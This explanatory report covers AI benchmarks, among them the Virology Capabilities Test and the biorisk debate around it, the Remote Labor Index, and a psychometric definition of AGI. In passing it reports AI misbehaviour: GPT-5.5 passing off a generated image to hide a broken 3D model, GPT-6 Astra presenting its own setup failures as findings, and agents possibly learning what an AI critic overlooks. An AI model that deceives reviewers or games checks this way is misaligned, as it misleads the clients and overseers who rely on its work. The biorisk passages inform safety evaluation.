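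Despite their different aims, the two exams share a method. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also looked for "shock value", meaning that a failure should seem absurd in such a capable system. The scores therefore do not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, just as low scores on ImageNet-A did not show how often classifiers failed on ordinary photographs.

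Wrong answer keys should be less of a problem here, because almost anyone can check an answer such as how many mugs are steaming. Contamination could still become a problem, so Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of the prompts. Google DeepMind also opened a three-week public competition with $50,000 in prizes for finding simple tasks that leading models still get wrong, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

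## 2025 and 2026: the Virology Capabilities Test

Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions related to weapons of mass destruction. CAIS measures this knowledge with separate tests. The first, WMDP, covers mostly textbook facts, and models soon did well on it. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), by Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers, reports scores of about 87% for OpenAI's o1 and 60% for human experts. But someone who knows the facts may still be unable to make an experiment work.

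Laboratory scientists depend on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how they pick up from experience and colleagues rather than from papers. It is harder to test than published knowledge, and it was thought to be a barrier to misuse. In Chow's TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Seth Donoughe of the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio said that a lack of expertise was a major reason past attempts to make biological weapons had failed.

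In April 2025, SecureBio, CAIS and researchers at two universities published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can help troubleshoot virology experiments.

### Choosing every correct statement

Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other virologists reviewed and edited them without knowing who had written them. The team also removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

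The test covers methods scientists use every day for legitimate research, some of which could also help someone make a dangerous virus. SecureBio left out material it judged too hazardous, and it says the test does not measure how hazardous a model is.

In the usual format, each question has four to ten statements, and a solver gets the point only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 (6.3%) and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024 (0.1%). Someone guessing on MMLU would score about 25% on average.

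The rule also lowers the scores of knowledgeable people. If a solver judges each statement correctly with probability p, and mistakes are independent, their chance of earning the point on a question with n statements is pⁿ.

| Statements judged correctly | Score with 4 statements | Score with 7 | Score with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 21% | 11% |
| 90% | 66% | 48% | 35% |
| 95% | 81% | 70% | 60% |

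When a question requires judging all seven statements correctly, raising accuracy on each statement from 80% to 90% more than doubles the score. A model that scores twice as high as a virologist therefore doesn't necessarily know twice as much. This calculation is only a rough guide because it treats mistakes as independent, and real mistakes tend to occur together.

Mistakes in the answer key add up in the same way. If the key were wrong about 2% of statements, a solver who judged every statement correctly would be marked wrong on about 13% of the seven-statement questions.

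### Virologists and models on the same questions

SecureBio gave virologists questions that matched their declared specialities and that they had not helped write or review. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The virologists averaged 22.1%.

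OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. It beat 94% of the virologists when compared with each on the questions that virologist had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and beat 81% of the virologists. The first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had released in February 2024, more than a year before the results were public.

The baseline probably understates what virologists can do at work, where they can spend days on a problem and ask for help. SecureBio describes doctoral students taking photographs and notes from failed experiments to several colleagues, which the test's rules did not allow. Internet access also helped less than it might have, because the team had removed questions that a web search could easily answer.

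Another possibility is that virologists disagree about the answers. Each answer reflects the consensus of a few experts. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying that consensus, while models were surprisingly good at it. SecureBio also found a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and it wondered how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

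These doubts weaken the claim that models are better than virologists more than the claim that models have practical knowledge. Novices who could search the internet but not use AI scored 5.1% when Zhang and colleagues gave them the test. A score of 44% is far above what guessing or an ordinary search would produce.

Scores have continued to rise. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* page, which tracks results on the test. The 2026 figures come from SecureBio's pre-release tests of OpenAI models.

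| Model or group | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialities | 2025 | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% |

According to SecureBio, GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to score higher than every virologist who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol set a new record. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was about two points, which is weak evidence that it is better at the test. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5's score a margin of 0.3 points, but that can only reflect differences between repeated runs. With 322 questions, the standard error due to the choice of questions is about 2.8 points.

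The best score rose by about 10 points in the 14 months after o3's release. The remaining room for improvement is hard to estimate without knowing how many answers in the key are wrong.

A revised version of the test, dated July 2026, has 279 questions, 107 of them without images. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open models on those 107. GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, and virologists scored 21.1%. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, but they show that models that far outscore virologists can now be downloaded.

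### What companies did with the scores

The test's makers sent their results to the leading AI companies months before publishing them. In February 2025 xAI acknowledged the paper in a risk management framework and said it would "potentially utilize" safeguards such as filters on virology questions. The Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* went further and said xAI had added new safeguards "as a result of the paper". This is the clearest case of a company responding to the test, but Hendrycks was xAI's safety adviser, so the company might have acted on his advice even without a benchmark.

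OpenAI told TIME that it had released o3 and o4-mini with new biological safeguards. It said the safeguards had flagged and blocked 98.7% of unsafe biology conversations in a thousand hours of adversarial testing. Chow presents the safeguards as a response to the paper but does not quote OpenAI as saying that the test prompted them.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic called the step precautionary, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model posed this risk.

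VCT was at most one of many influences on the decision. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues say one factor in the decision was a different evaluation, a trial of how much the model helped novices with tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. Chow reports that Anthropic had published VCT results for earlier models without proposing specific safeguards in response.

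By late 2025 the test was a common reference point. Major laboratories shared it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks), as quoted in TakeoverBench. In 2026 OpenAI turned off its biological content filters so that SecureBio could test GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release. VCT was one of several tests in each assessment, alongside longer computer-based tasks and open-ended conversations with the models.

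A high score does not always lead to stronger safeguards. In November 2026 Reflection AI released the weights of its model Beam, which scored 52% on the questions without images. The company still rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", because under its framework it considers only the risk a release adds to what comparable open models already pose. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the same, and two other open models scored higher. Each release judged this way can make the next one easier to justify, even if the combined risk of all the open models is serious.

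Open models also limit the remedy that Hendrycks proposed in 2025. He told TIME that companies would be reckless not to have good safeguards within six months. He wanted them to give trusted researchers full access and keep the most dangerous virology skills from anonymous users, rather than slow development. A company can restrict access this way on its own website, but it can't check who uses a model that anyone can download.

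Safeguards on closed models were still uneven in mid-2026. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts on another SecureBio test, while the best models refused over 90%. CAIS also tests refusals in its index of risky behaviour, using a set drawn from VCT.

The test's role in government decisions is harder to trace. The Frontier Model Forum says regulators can use it, but the UK's AI Security Institute has reported results from its own biology tasks. The OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, records the press coverage and is not an official assessment of the risk.

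### From written answers to laboratory work

Hendrycks and Hiscott considered a VCT score a "reasonable proxy" for useful virological ability. They argued that the risk of a biological attack depends partly on how many people have the necessary skills. By their estimate, top virology programmes had produced only a few hundred such people, while hundreds of millions could use a chatbot. They concluded that public access to these models increased the risk "by orders of magnitude".

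That conclusion equates access to good answers with having the skill. Ho and Berg thought VCT was much more informative than WMDP because it targets practical knowledge, but they were wary of inferring danger from any written test. They argued that a low score would be good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that the meaning of a high score is unclear because a written test does not measure manual skill or show whether someone could obtain a laboratory. They still thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified, since the evidence did not rule out the danger.

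Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices can get correct answers out of a model. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy worked on VCT and other biology tests, alternating between tasks with and without AI. They scored 27.7% on VCT with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%. The benefit was large, but o3, one of the models they could use, had scored 43.8% by itself, so the novices evidently missed a good part of what the models could offer, even on a written test.

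*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest controlled trial so far of whether better answers from models lead to better laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in a laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the companies' safety classifiers off. They chose these models partly because of their VCT scores.

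The participants had to complete tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training, a four-hour introduction to using language models, and a description of each task's goal, but no instructions for reaching it. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made people worse, nor is it strong evidence that AI failed to help. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

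Other measures favoured the AI group:

- In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, which is significant.
- The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- A model that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

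Hong and colleagues ran the combined analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Together, the results suggest that AI gave novices a modest advantage, much smaller than the fivefold difference on the written test.

The participants' behaviour helps explain the gap. VCT's questions contain the relevant details in expert vocabulary, whereas a novice has to notice what matters, describe it and recognise a wrong answer. In one task the models often gave incorrect details, and people with AI requested the right materials no more often than people without it. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded an image, though most VCT questions include one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

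SecureBio had anticipated part of this objection. It conceded that asking a detailed troubleshooting question takes some expertise, but argued that beginners can use manuals and the models themselves to get far enough to need expert help. The trial suggests that eight weeks was too short for most people to get that far.

The UK's AI Security Institute is more worried about novices. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. In internal studies, it also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

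These findings are consistent with the trial. VCT measures something closer to writing a workable plan than to carrying one out, and the success of some novices with AI does not show how many would have succeeded without it. Hong and colleagues report that other public studies of hands-on work are rare and either had ten or fewer participants or used short tasks.

The trial is also dated, because it began with models of o3's generation and the best VCT score has since risen by about 10 points. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because future models and tools may be easier for novices to use.

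Novices may be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum discussion of the trial, argues that AI will become dangerously helpful to trained people before novices. Someone who already knows the techniques can use a good suggestion and discard a bad one. VCT's expert questions are probably a better guide to how much a model could help such a person. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in its main techniques, so it did not test how much AI helps trained people.

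Experts may not use a model even if it scores well on the benchmark. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had worked on the benchmark whether a model that matched them on problems like these would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none of them was using language models at work.

### Why the questions are not public

VCT is available only to selected groups, whereas anyone can download MMLU or the main part of Humanity's Last Exam. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* lists these groups as safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on the subject. The forum supported the test's development through its AI Safety Fund and later helped pay for the trial by Hong and colleagues.

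Restricting access to the test reduces the risk of contamination and helps keep hundreds of reviewed solutions to practical virology problems from people who might misuse them. It also makes it harder for a developer to train a model on those solutions and so improve the skills that the test is meant to monitor. The restriction depends on trust, however, because the companies whose models are tested can also obtain the questions.

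Because access to the test is restricted, few outsiders can check its answer key, as researchers did with MMLU's virology questions, where they found many errors. SecureBio reviewed its questions far more carefully, but readers have to rely on the people with access to find out how many of the answers other virologists would dispute.

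## 2025 and 2026: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) scores AI agents on finished freelance work, unlike the Virology Capabilities Test, which scores written answers. An agent receives the instructions and files for a job, such as making an animated advertisement or a set of floor plans, and people compare its product with the one a professional made. When CAIS and Scale AI released the index in October 2025, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

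### Where the projects come from

The index, described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), has 240 projects in 23 fields, including 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio, game development and data analysis. To collect most of them, the team recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The freelancers supplied the instructions, the input files and their own finished product, and most also reported how long the job had taken and what it had cost. About 40 projects came from other sources, such as work the team found online and used with its makers' permission.

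Together the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, but a few very large jobs raise these averages. The medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

The team left out jobs that require physical labour, teamwork or conversations with the client. It also left out work that nobody can judge immediately, such as improving a website's search ranking, and excluded most legal work for privacy reasons. It excluded content writing because AI could already do many such projects. This resembles the adversarial filtering behind ImageNet-A, but it removes a whole field instead of single items, and it makes the score lower than AI would get on freelance work in general. Leaving out jobs that involve talking to clients probably raises the score.

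Only ten of the projects are public. The team keeps the other 230 private to prevent contamination.

### Redesigning a ring

One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a "marquise" stone, which is long and pointed at both ends, instead of the original's rectangular "emerald-cut" stone. The job was to deliver a 3D model of the new ring and photorealistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold. The input file contained a photograph of the original ring and a table of its specifications.

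An agent gets the brief and the input file but not the professional's ring, and it is not allowed to ask questions. It has to build the model, produce the pictures and save everything in formats that the evaluators' viewing software can open.

The evaluators then compare the agent's files with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts:

1. A reasonable client would not accept the AI's work.
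2. The AI's work meets the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The AI's work is acceptable and better than the professional's.

Three people judge each project independently, and the majority decides. If the professional's version has small flaws, they excuse similar ones in the AI's.

The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is judged at least as good as the professional's:

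Automation rate = projects with verdict 2 or 3 / all projects

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, describes how newer models handled the ring. Fable 5's version looked much better than those of earlier models, but on closer inspection, the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. Because a client would not have accepted the work, it received no partial credit and added nothing to Fable 5's score.

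Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading projects against detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They used human judges instead, despite Hendrycks and Woodside's 2022 advice to score benchmarks automatically.

### How reliable the verdicts are

At launch, evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed. High agreement is almost guaranteed when nearly every project fails. Two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²).

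The team's other checks are more informative. It reviewed every deliverable that the evaluators had passed, to remove undeserved successes. Two authors also rechecked a random sample of 50 verdicts and found no case where the evaluators had wrongly preferred the professional's work. With a sample that small, they could conclude only that such mistakes probably affected no more than 5.8% of cases. If the true figure had been 5.8%, the best agent's real score would have been about 8% instead of 2.5%, so the launch results were clearly low but not precise to a tenth of a percentage point.

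AI work becomes harder to judge as it improves. At launch, evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on a project, partly because many deliverables had glaring faults. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less as AI work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, an assessment for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) noted that CAIS had not said how many judges it used for models tested after the launch. They also wondered how evaluators were led to think like a paying customer rather than judge by superficial qualities. These doubts matter more now that a model passes about a hundred projects than they did when the best agent passed six.

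### Scores from October 2025 to November 2026

The last column of this table converts each percentage into a number of projects.

| Model | Result published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
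| Claude Fable 5.1 | By November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | By November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last four scores come from a table on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. Opus 5.5 is one project ahead of GPT-6 Astra, so the order of those two isn't meaningful. Fable 5.2's score has a standard error of about 3 points, so its lead is far too large to be due to chance.

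Early reports in the newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1%. The Chinese outlet 新智元 explained in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. Fable 5 had passed 35 of those, or 16.1%. CAIS noted that the missing 22 were spread evenly over fields and levels of difficulty, and that Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed them all. The final figure of 15.8% implies that it passed three of them.

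At launch, the agents' automation rates were too close to distinguish them well. The team therefore also asked evaluators to compare two agents' work on the same project, and converted the results into Elo ratings. The professionals' rating is fixed at 1,000, and a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Manus, a commercial AI agent, had a rating of 509, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 411. The 98-point gap gives odds of 10^(98/400), or about 1.8 to 1, so Manus should win about 64% of comparisons between them, even though both failed nearly every project.

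The index also measures performance in dollars. The six projects Manus passed were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so they were cheaper than average.

Another measure, "autoflation", is the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of the whole set of projects. Suppose professionals would charge $100, $200 and $700 for three projects, and an AI can do only the first, for $5. The set now costs $905 instead of $1,000, so autoflation is 9.5%. The measure leaves out what a client would spend on the two failed attempts and on checking which of the three was acceptable.

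### Better models or better testing

Part of the rise since 2025 may come from changes in how CAIS and Scale AI test the models. At launch, they used weak scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts).

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Commercial agents, Scale AI's computer-use scaffold or the command-line tool OpenHands | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with computer use added |
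| Time per project | One hour by default on the computer-use scaffold | Up to 24 hours |
| Software | Few relevant programs installed | Over 30 professional programs |
| Review | No separate reviewer | A critic agent that sends work back |
| Cost per project | $2.34 on average, never above $30 | Limit of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |

Claude Code and Codex CLI are the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to software developers. CAIS added a tool that lets the model take a screenshot, click or type, and take another screenshot. The model can then operate programs such as the 3D modelling program Blender, as well as type commands.

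The critic is a separate agent that acts as a demanding client. It opens the files, compares them with the brief and lists what is wrong. The first agent then revises its work until the critic accepts it or the money runs out. According to the Center for AI Safety, agents tend to overrate their own work, and the critic improved results.

These changes address many of the faults that evaluators found in 2025. At launch, about 36% of deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. A second look or more time could prevent many of these mistakes. But 46% of deliverables were of poor quality, which is harder to fix by checking because the agent needs the skill to do better.

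Some evidence suggests that better testing was not enough by itself. Brand and Burnham reported that CAIS and Scale AI had already extended the time limit and installed more software when they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. In July, Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8, although both ran in Claude Code with a critic.

Fable 5 had three times the budget, but its tokens cost more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists a price of $50 per million output tokens. CAIS set the budget limits high enough that few projects would reach them, so the larger budget probably explains little of Fable 5's lead.

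Running an older model such as Opus 4.6 in the July setup would directly test how much of the rise from 4.17% to 8.3% came from the models. The July update includes no such run, so that share is unknown. A rerun would be expensive because people would have to judge the results again.

The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is easier to attribute to the model. Anthropic's table shows both, with Fable 5.2 run at "high" effort and Fable 5.1 at its highest setting. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price 20% lower than Fable 5.1's, so the same budget would buy 25% more tokens, which is unlikely to more than double a score. But the table does not state the budget or scaffold for either model, so a change in the setup could still have contributed.

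Better vision may have helped, because an agent that sees more accurately can find more faults in its own designs. Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on a test of reading charts, compared with 44.8% for Fable 5.1. But vision cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% on the same test and only 20.8% on the index.

A higher automation rate does not automatically make AI cheaper than a freelancer. Fable 5 passed about one project in six. If every attempt had used the full $150 budget, each acceptable product would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a professional. Most attempts presumably cost less than the limit, and prices have since fallen, but the $950 excludes the cost of checking the work.

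### An automatic judge that was too generous

Because human judging is slow and expensive, CAIS built an AI agent to do it. The automatic judge opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. CAIS adjusted the judge's threshold until its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Human judges | Automatic judge |
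|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automatic judge ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it gave the newest models two to three times their actual success rate. Matching the overall pass rate on older models was a weak check, because a judge can pass the right number of projects and still pass the wrong ones.

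In a project to redesign a bathroom, for example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the new room that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. To notice the deception, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around in it, and current agents are poor at operating such software.

The critic may have made the problem worse. An agent that revises its work until an AI critic approves it may learn which faults the critic overlooks, and the automatic judge could overlook the same ones. CAIS could test this by comparing the judge's mistakes on work made with and without a critic.

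For now, CAIS uses human judges to measure the automation rate and considers an automatic judge useful only for tracking relative progress. Human judging also makes it harder for developers to train a model directly on the score.

### Long projects are not harder for AI

Some researchers describe a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task it can reliably complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The method works in software development, where models tend to fail more often on longer tasks, so researchers can fit a falling curve to the success rates and find, for example, the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

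On the Remote Labor Index, models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a person would need for the task increased. Models still could not transcribe music or test a game in real time, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they could produce in minutes some digital art and code that would take a person hours.

The data are rough. Freelancers reported their own hours, often in round numbers, and 16% of the projects have no completion time. GPT-5.5 passed only 15 projects, so dividing them by length leaves only a few in each group. The July results are good evidence against a steep decline, but a gentle one could easily go undetected. Fable 5.2's 99 successes would allow a better test.

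If the pattern holds, forecasts based on the length of coding tasks that models can complete are a poor guide to how they will do on other remote work. A model that can finish a programming project that takes a person a week may still be unable to do a music transcription job that takes a person an hour.

### Other tests of paid work

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared the index with two other benchmarks. OpenAI built GDPval, and the company Mercor built APEX-Agents.

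| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Source | Real freelance projects | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them, with changes to make them harder |
| Content | Mostly visual and audio products | Mostly research and writing, in 44 occupations | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
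| Judging | People compare AI and human work | People compare AI and human work | An AI applies a checklist |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

AI scored 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 74% on GDPval, although both scores measure the share of tasks on which AI matched or beat a professional. Much of the difference comes from the kinds of work tested. AI was far better at producing text than at producing 3D models and videos, and the Remote Labor Index had excluded some kinds of writing for that reason. In early 2026, someone who looked at only one of the benchmarks could have concluded that AI was close to matching professionals or nowhere near it, depending on which one they chose.

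Mazeika and colleagues wrote at launch that "most economically valuable remote work" was far beyond AI agents. GDPval shows that a low score on mostly multimedia projects could not establish this claim for all remote work. It does not refute the claim, because its tasks are shorter and tidier than most jobs.

APEX-Agents is closer to office life in that its agents have to find the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished work and files from unrelated projects. The other two benchmarks supply only what the task requires, although Brand and Burnham thought this fairly realistic for freelancers, who usually know little about a client's business.

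Progress on one of these tests does not guarantee progress on another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singled out the new model's gain on the Remote Labor Index as large and important. He also noted that the cheaper Opus 5.5 was still slightly ahead on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval in which an AI judges the work.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields and that many tasks are not worth the price of the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, therefore does not try to cover the economy evenly. It has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, finance and biology. That is a sensible choice for tracking where the best models are most valuable, but a poor one for finding out which workers they might affect, and a graphic designer, for example, would learn more from the Remote Labor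 Index.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work. In an earlier attempt, its researcher Anson Ho found that AI failed all of his tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) extended this to a wider set of regular tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch*, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

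This score gives credit for partial success, unlike the automation rate. An otherwise excellent report with one serious error might meet 90% of Epoch's requirements and still be unusable. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models under test, which someone who did not check the setup might have published.

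Epoch removed one task, which was to make a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI can do keeps a test useful, but the average score then understates how much of the original work AI can do.

The November follow-up included the model that scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. The two results are compatible because a freelancer receives a complete brief and delivers one product, while a researcher also has to decide what is worth doing and notice when an experiment has gone wrong.

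### Why 41.3% is not a share of jobs

The automation rate counts projects, but a job involves much more than completing projects with full instructions. A freelance designer also finds clients, works out what they want, agrees a price and makes changes after they see a draft. The index covers only the work between the client's explanation and the first delivery. Brand and Burnham thought its tasks were too self-contained to show that AI could replace whole jobs. They expected high scores to mean that workers would spend less time producing things and more time delegating and checking.

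The projects are not a representative sample of work either. They come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and each project counts equally, however common that kind of work is. For example, if models passed 80% of projects in a field with 10 projects and 20% in a field with 30, their combined pass rate would be 35%. But if the first field had three times as many real jobs as the second, their pass rate weighted by real jobs would be 65%. Freelance projects are also only part of remote work, which includes work by employees who spend years learning how their organisation operates.

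A client can't simply hand 41% of the work to AI, because nobody knows in advance which projects will succeed. Checking whether a project succeeded may require someone with the skills to do the job. For example, GPT-5.5's bathroom picture would have fooled a client who did not open the 3D model.

The score can also understate AI's usefulness. A professional jeweller might correct the prongs on Fable 5's ring much faster than she could design a new one, yet the ring counts as a failure. AI could therefore change how freelancers work, and how many are needed, well before it can complete most projects alone.

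Mazeika and colleagues note that when electronic calculators replaced human ones, those workers could move to tasks that calculators could not do. They argue that an AI that could automate all current remote work, without special preparation for particular tasks, would probably have the general abilities to do new jobs too. This is plausible, but a high score on the index would not show that an AI can do all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues say that even a model with a perfect score might do worse than people on the work they left out.

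Measuring AI's effect on jobs requires labour-market data. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. The larger budgets do not show whether freelancers overall gained or lost, because clients who can do a job with AI may never advertise it.

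## 2025 and 2026: defining AGI as a score on tests of human cognition

CAIS released a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in October 2025, the same month as the Remote Labor Index. The index scores finished work, whereas the definition covers the abilities needed to do it, such as reasoning, memory and sight. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, meaning the breadth and depth of that person's skills.

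Researchers wanted a score because people kept changing what they meant by AGI as AI mastered one task after another. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes a writer's conversation with a friend who thought most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike.

Vague definitions also make forecasts hard to compare. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) noted in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy thought AGI was about a decade away, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as early as 2026. The two may have disagreed about the pace of progress or been describing different things. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, hoped that a testable standard would help separate these two kinds of disagreement.

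### How psychologists sort human abilities

The definition takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method used to look for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could explain why people's scores on many tests are correlated.

Suppose a thousand people take two verbal tests (vocabulary and general knowledge) and two spatial tests (mental rotation of shapes and mental paper-folding). Scores on the two verbal tests correlate at 0.6, as do scores on the two spatial tests, but scores on a verbal and a spatial test correlate at only about 0.3. Two factors, one verbal and one spatial, would explain this pattern.

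A test's "loading" is its correlation with its factor. If two tests have nothing in common except one factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary and 0.75 for general knowledge give a correlation of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If mental rotation has a loading of 0.8 on the other factor, and the two factors have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between mental rotation and vocabulary is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32.

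CHC theory, which draws on a century of such studies, arranges abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which name goes with which face. The middle level contains about 16 broad abilities, such as working memory. The top level is a general factor, known as *g*, included because people who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in others. Nearly all major intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

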